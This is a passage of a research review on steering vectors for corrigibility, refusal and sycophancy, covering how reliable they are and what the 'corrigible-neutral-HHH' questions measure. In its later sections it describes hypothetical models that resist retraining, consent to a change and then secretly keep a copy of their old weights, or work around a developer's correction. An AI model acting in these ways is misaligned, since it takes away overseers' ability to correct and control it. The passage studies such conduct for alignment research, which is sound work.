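Their method takes a difference in means over closely matched prompts, each built from a multiple-choice question with two answers. In one corrigibility question, the developers would like the model to use more slang, and the model must answer "Do you consent to this change?" The researchers ran the model on the question followed by the letter of the corrigible answer, ran it again with the other letter, and averaged the difference in activations at the letter over many questions. They then added or subtracted the resulting vector while the model answered new questions. The table shows the average probability that Llama 2 13B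 gave to the answer matching each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Adding the corrigibility vector had by far the largest effect of the three. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered sycophancy, although it was meant to raise it. The pattern changes when models answer in their own words. GPT-4 rated how strongly Llama 2 7B's answers showed each behaviour. Adding the corrigibility vector raised the average corrigibility rating from 2.82 to 4.70, while adding the refusal vector left the average refusal rating at 4.62.

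The three vectors are not evidence that corrigibility, refusal and sycophancy are separate, because the method produces one vector per dataset and would have produced three even if the model had only one deference variable. In their main analysis, Panickssery and colleagues compare each vector with its counterparts from other layers and from the base model, not with the vectors for other behaviours. Steering worked best at about the same depth for all the behaviours, which suggests that the model processes them at a similar stage but doesn't show that it uses the same direction for them.

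To compare the vectors properly, a researcher would have to add each one and measure all three behaviours, then repeat the test with ablation. The questions could also create misleading overlap between the vectors. The corrigible answer is usually to agree to a proposal, so the corrigibility vector might point away from refusal and towards sycophancy only because it represents agreement. Questions whose corrigible answer is "no", such as whether the model would try to prevent its own retraining, would help to separate corrigibility from agreement.

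Vectors from the base model also steered the chat model, especially in layers 10 to 15. At least some of what the corrigibility vector captures must therefore come from ordinary text, as with the refusal direction. This may be the difference between characters who accept a proposal and those who object to it.

The result depended heavily on the system prompt. When the prompt instructed the 13B model to be corrigible, adding the vector brought the probability of the corrigible answer to 0.93. When it instructed the model to be incorrigible, adding the vector raised that probability only from 0.53 to 0.59. As with instructed refusal, a model that resists change because it was instructed to is deferring to whoever wrote the instruction, so a stronger general tendency to defer would have no clear effect on the probability in this second case.

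### How reliably the corrigibility vector works

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many individual questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, applied the same method to 40 datasets in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They measured how quickly the model's preference for the target answer rose as they increased the strength of each vector. On several datasets, the preference fell instead for nearly half of the questions.

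Corrigibility was one of the more successful cases. Its typical effect was large, and the effects on individual questions varied a lot but clustered around a single value instead of splitting into two groups. Tan and colleagues also found that the corrigibility vector worked better when the corrigible answer was option B, although they had balanced the letters when building it. Part of the measured effect therefore depends on the format of the test rather than on a disposition to accept correction.

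They also changed the prompts, for example by having the system prompt encourage a behaviour while the user's message discouraged it. Vectors that worked on the original prompts generally still worked, but less well on average, particularly in Qwen.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering Llama 2 7B shifted its answers in the wrong direction on about a third of test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual questions pointed the same way. Steering worked relatively well on the corrigibility dataset, which therefore suggests that the model has a fairly consistent direction for answering those particular questions.

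The direction of a vector also depends on the format of the prompts. Braun and colleagues found that vectors for the same behaviour from different formats had cosines ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. A cosine of 0.3 between a corrigibility vector and a sycophancy vector would therefore be weak evidence that the two behaviours have different directions if the vectors came from different formats. It would be much stronger evidence if the format were fixed, because vectors from repeated samples of a few hundred examples of one behaviour then had cosines above 0.99.

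A steering vector can also fail because of how the activations are spread out. Braun's thesis illustrates two clusters of activations that overlap when projected onto the line between their means but separate well along a different line. This can happen when both clusters are long and narrow and lie side by side at a slant. The difference in means would then fail to separate clusters that a trained classifier would separate.

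A vector's name can also be a poor guide to its effects. Most people use "sycophancy" to mean agreement with users. For comparison with their own method, Kumar and Chopra built sycophancy vectors the same way as Panickssery and colleagues, and tuned the layer and strength for each model. The vectors changed agreement with wrong users by at most 2.8 percentage points, but lowered agreement with wrong sources by between 3.3 and 17 points.

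### What consent to a change measures

Even a perfectly reliable vector would show only that researchers can steer answers to the questions in "corrigible-neutral-HHH", the dataset that all three groups used. Those questions test a narrow part of corrigibility, partly because the changes they propose are neutral, as the name suggests, meaning that the new goal is about as helpful and harmless as the old one. Agreeing to use slang, for example, is easy for a model that has no objection to it. A harder question would propose a change that conflicts with what the model was trained to value.

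The questions also give little detail about who is asking. Some mention programmers, while others just use "we". A model that consents to everything gets full marks, but under Hudson's definition, which requires changes to come through designated channels, a model should refuse a stranger's proposal to rewrite its goals. Varying the sender would make it easy to distinguish models that consent to everything from models that accept changes only through designated channels.

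Consenting to a change of goal is also different from not interfering with it. A model could say it would rather keep its current goal, then do nothing to stop its developers from replacing it. Another could consent and later try to keep a copy of its old weights. The questions count the first model as incorrigible and the second as corrigible. Soares and colleagues' account would reverse these labels, because their requirements concern what a system does to its programmers' ability to correct it. In a multiple-choice test, the model has no way to interfere.

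All three groups added or subtracted their vectors instead of using directional ablation, so their results don't show whether a model needs the corrigibility direction to accept a change. A stronger experiment would give a model a long task with tools, have a developer interrupt it with a correction, and record whether the model complies or works around the interruption. Researchers could then ablate the corrigibility direction, Kumar and Chopra's source direction and their user direction one at a time, and measure how each ablation affects the model's tendency to accept the correction, believe a document and agree with a user.
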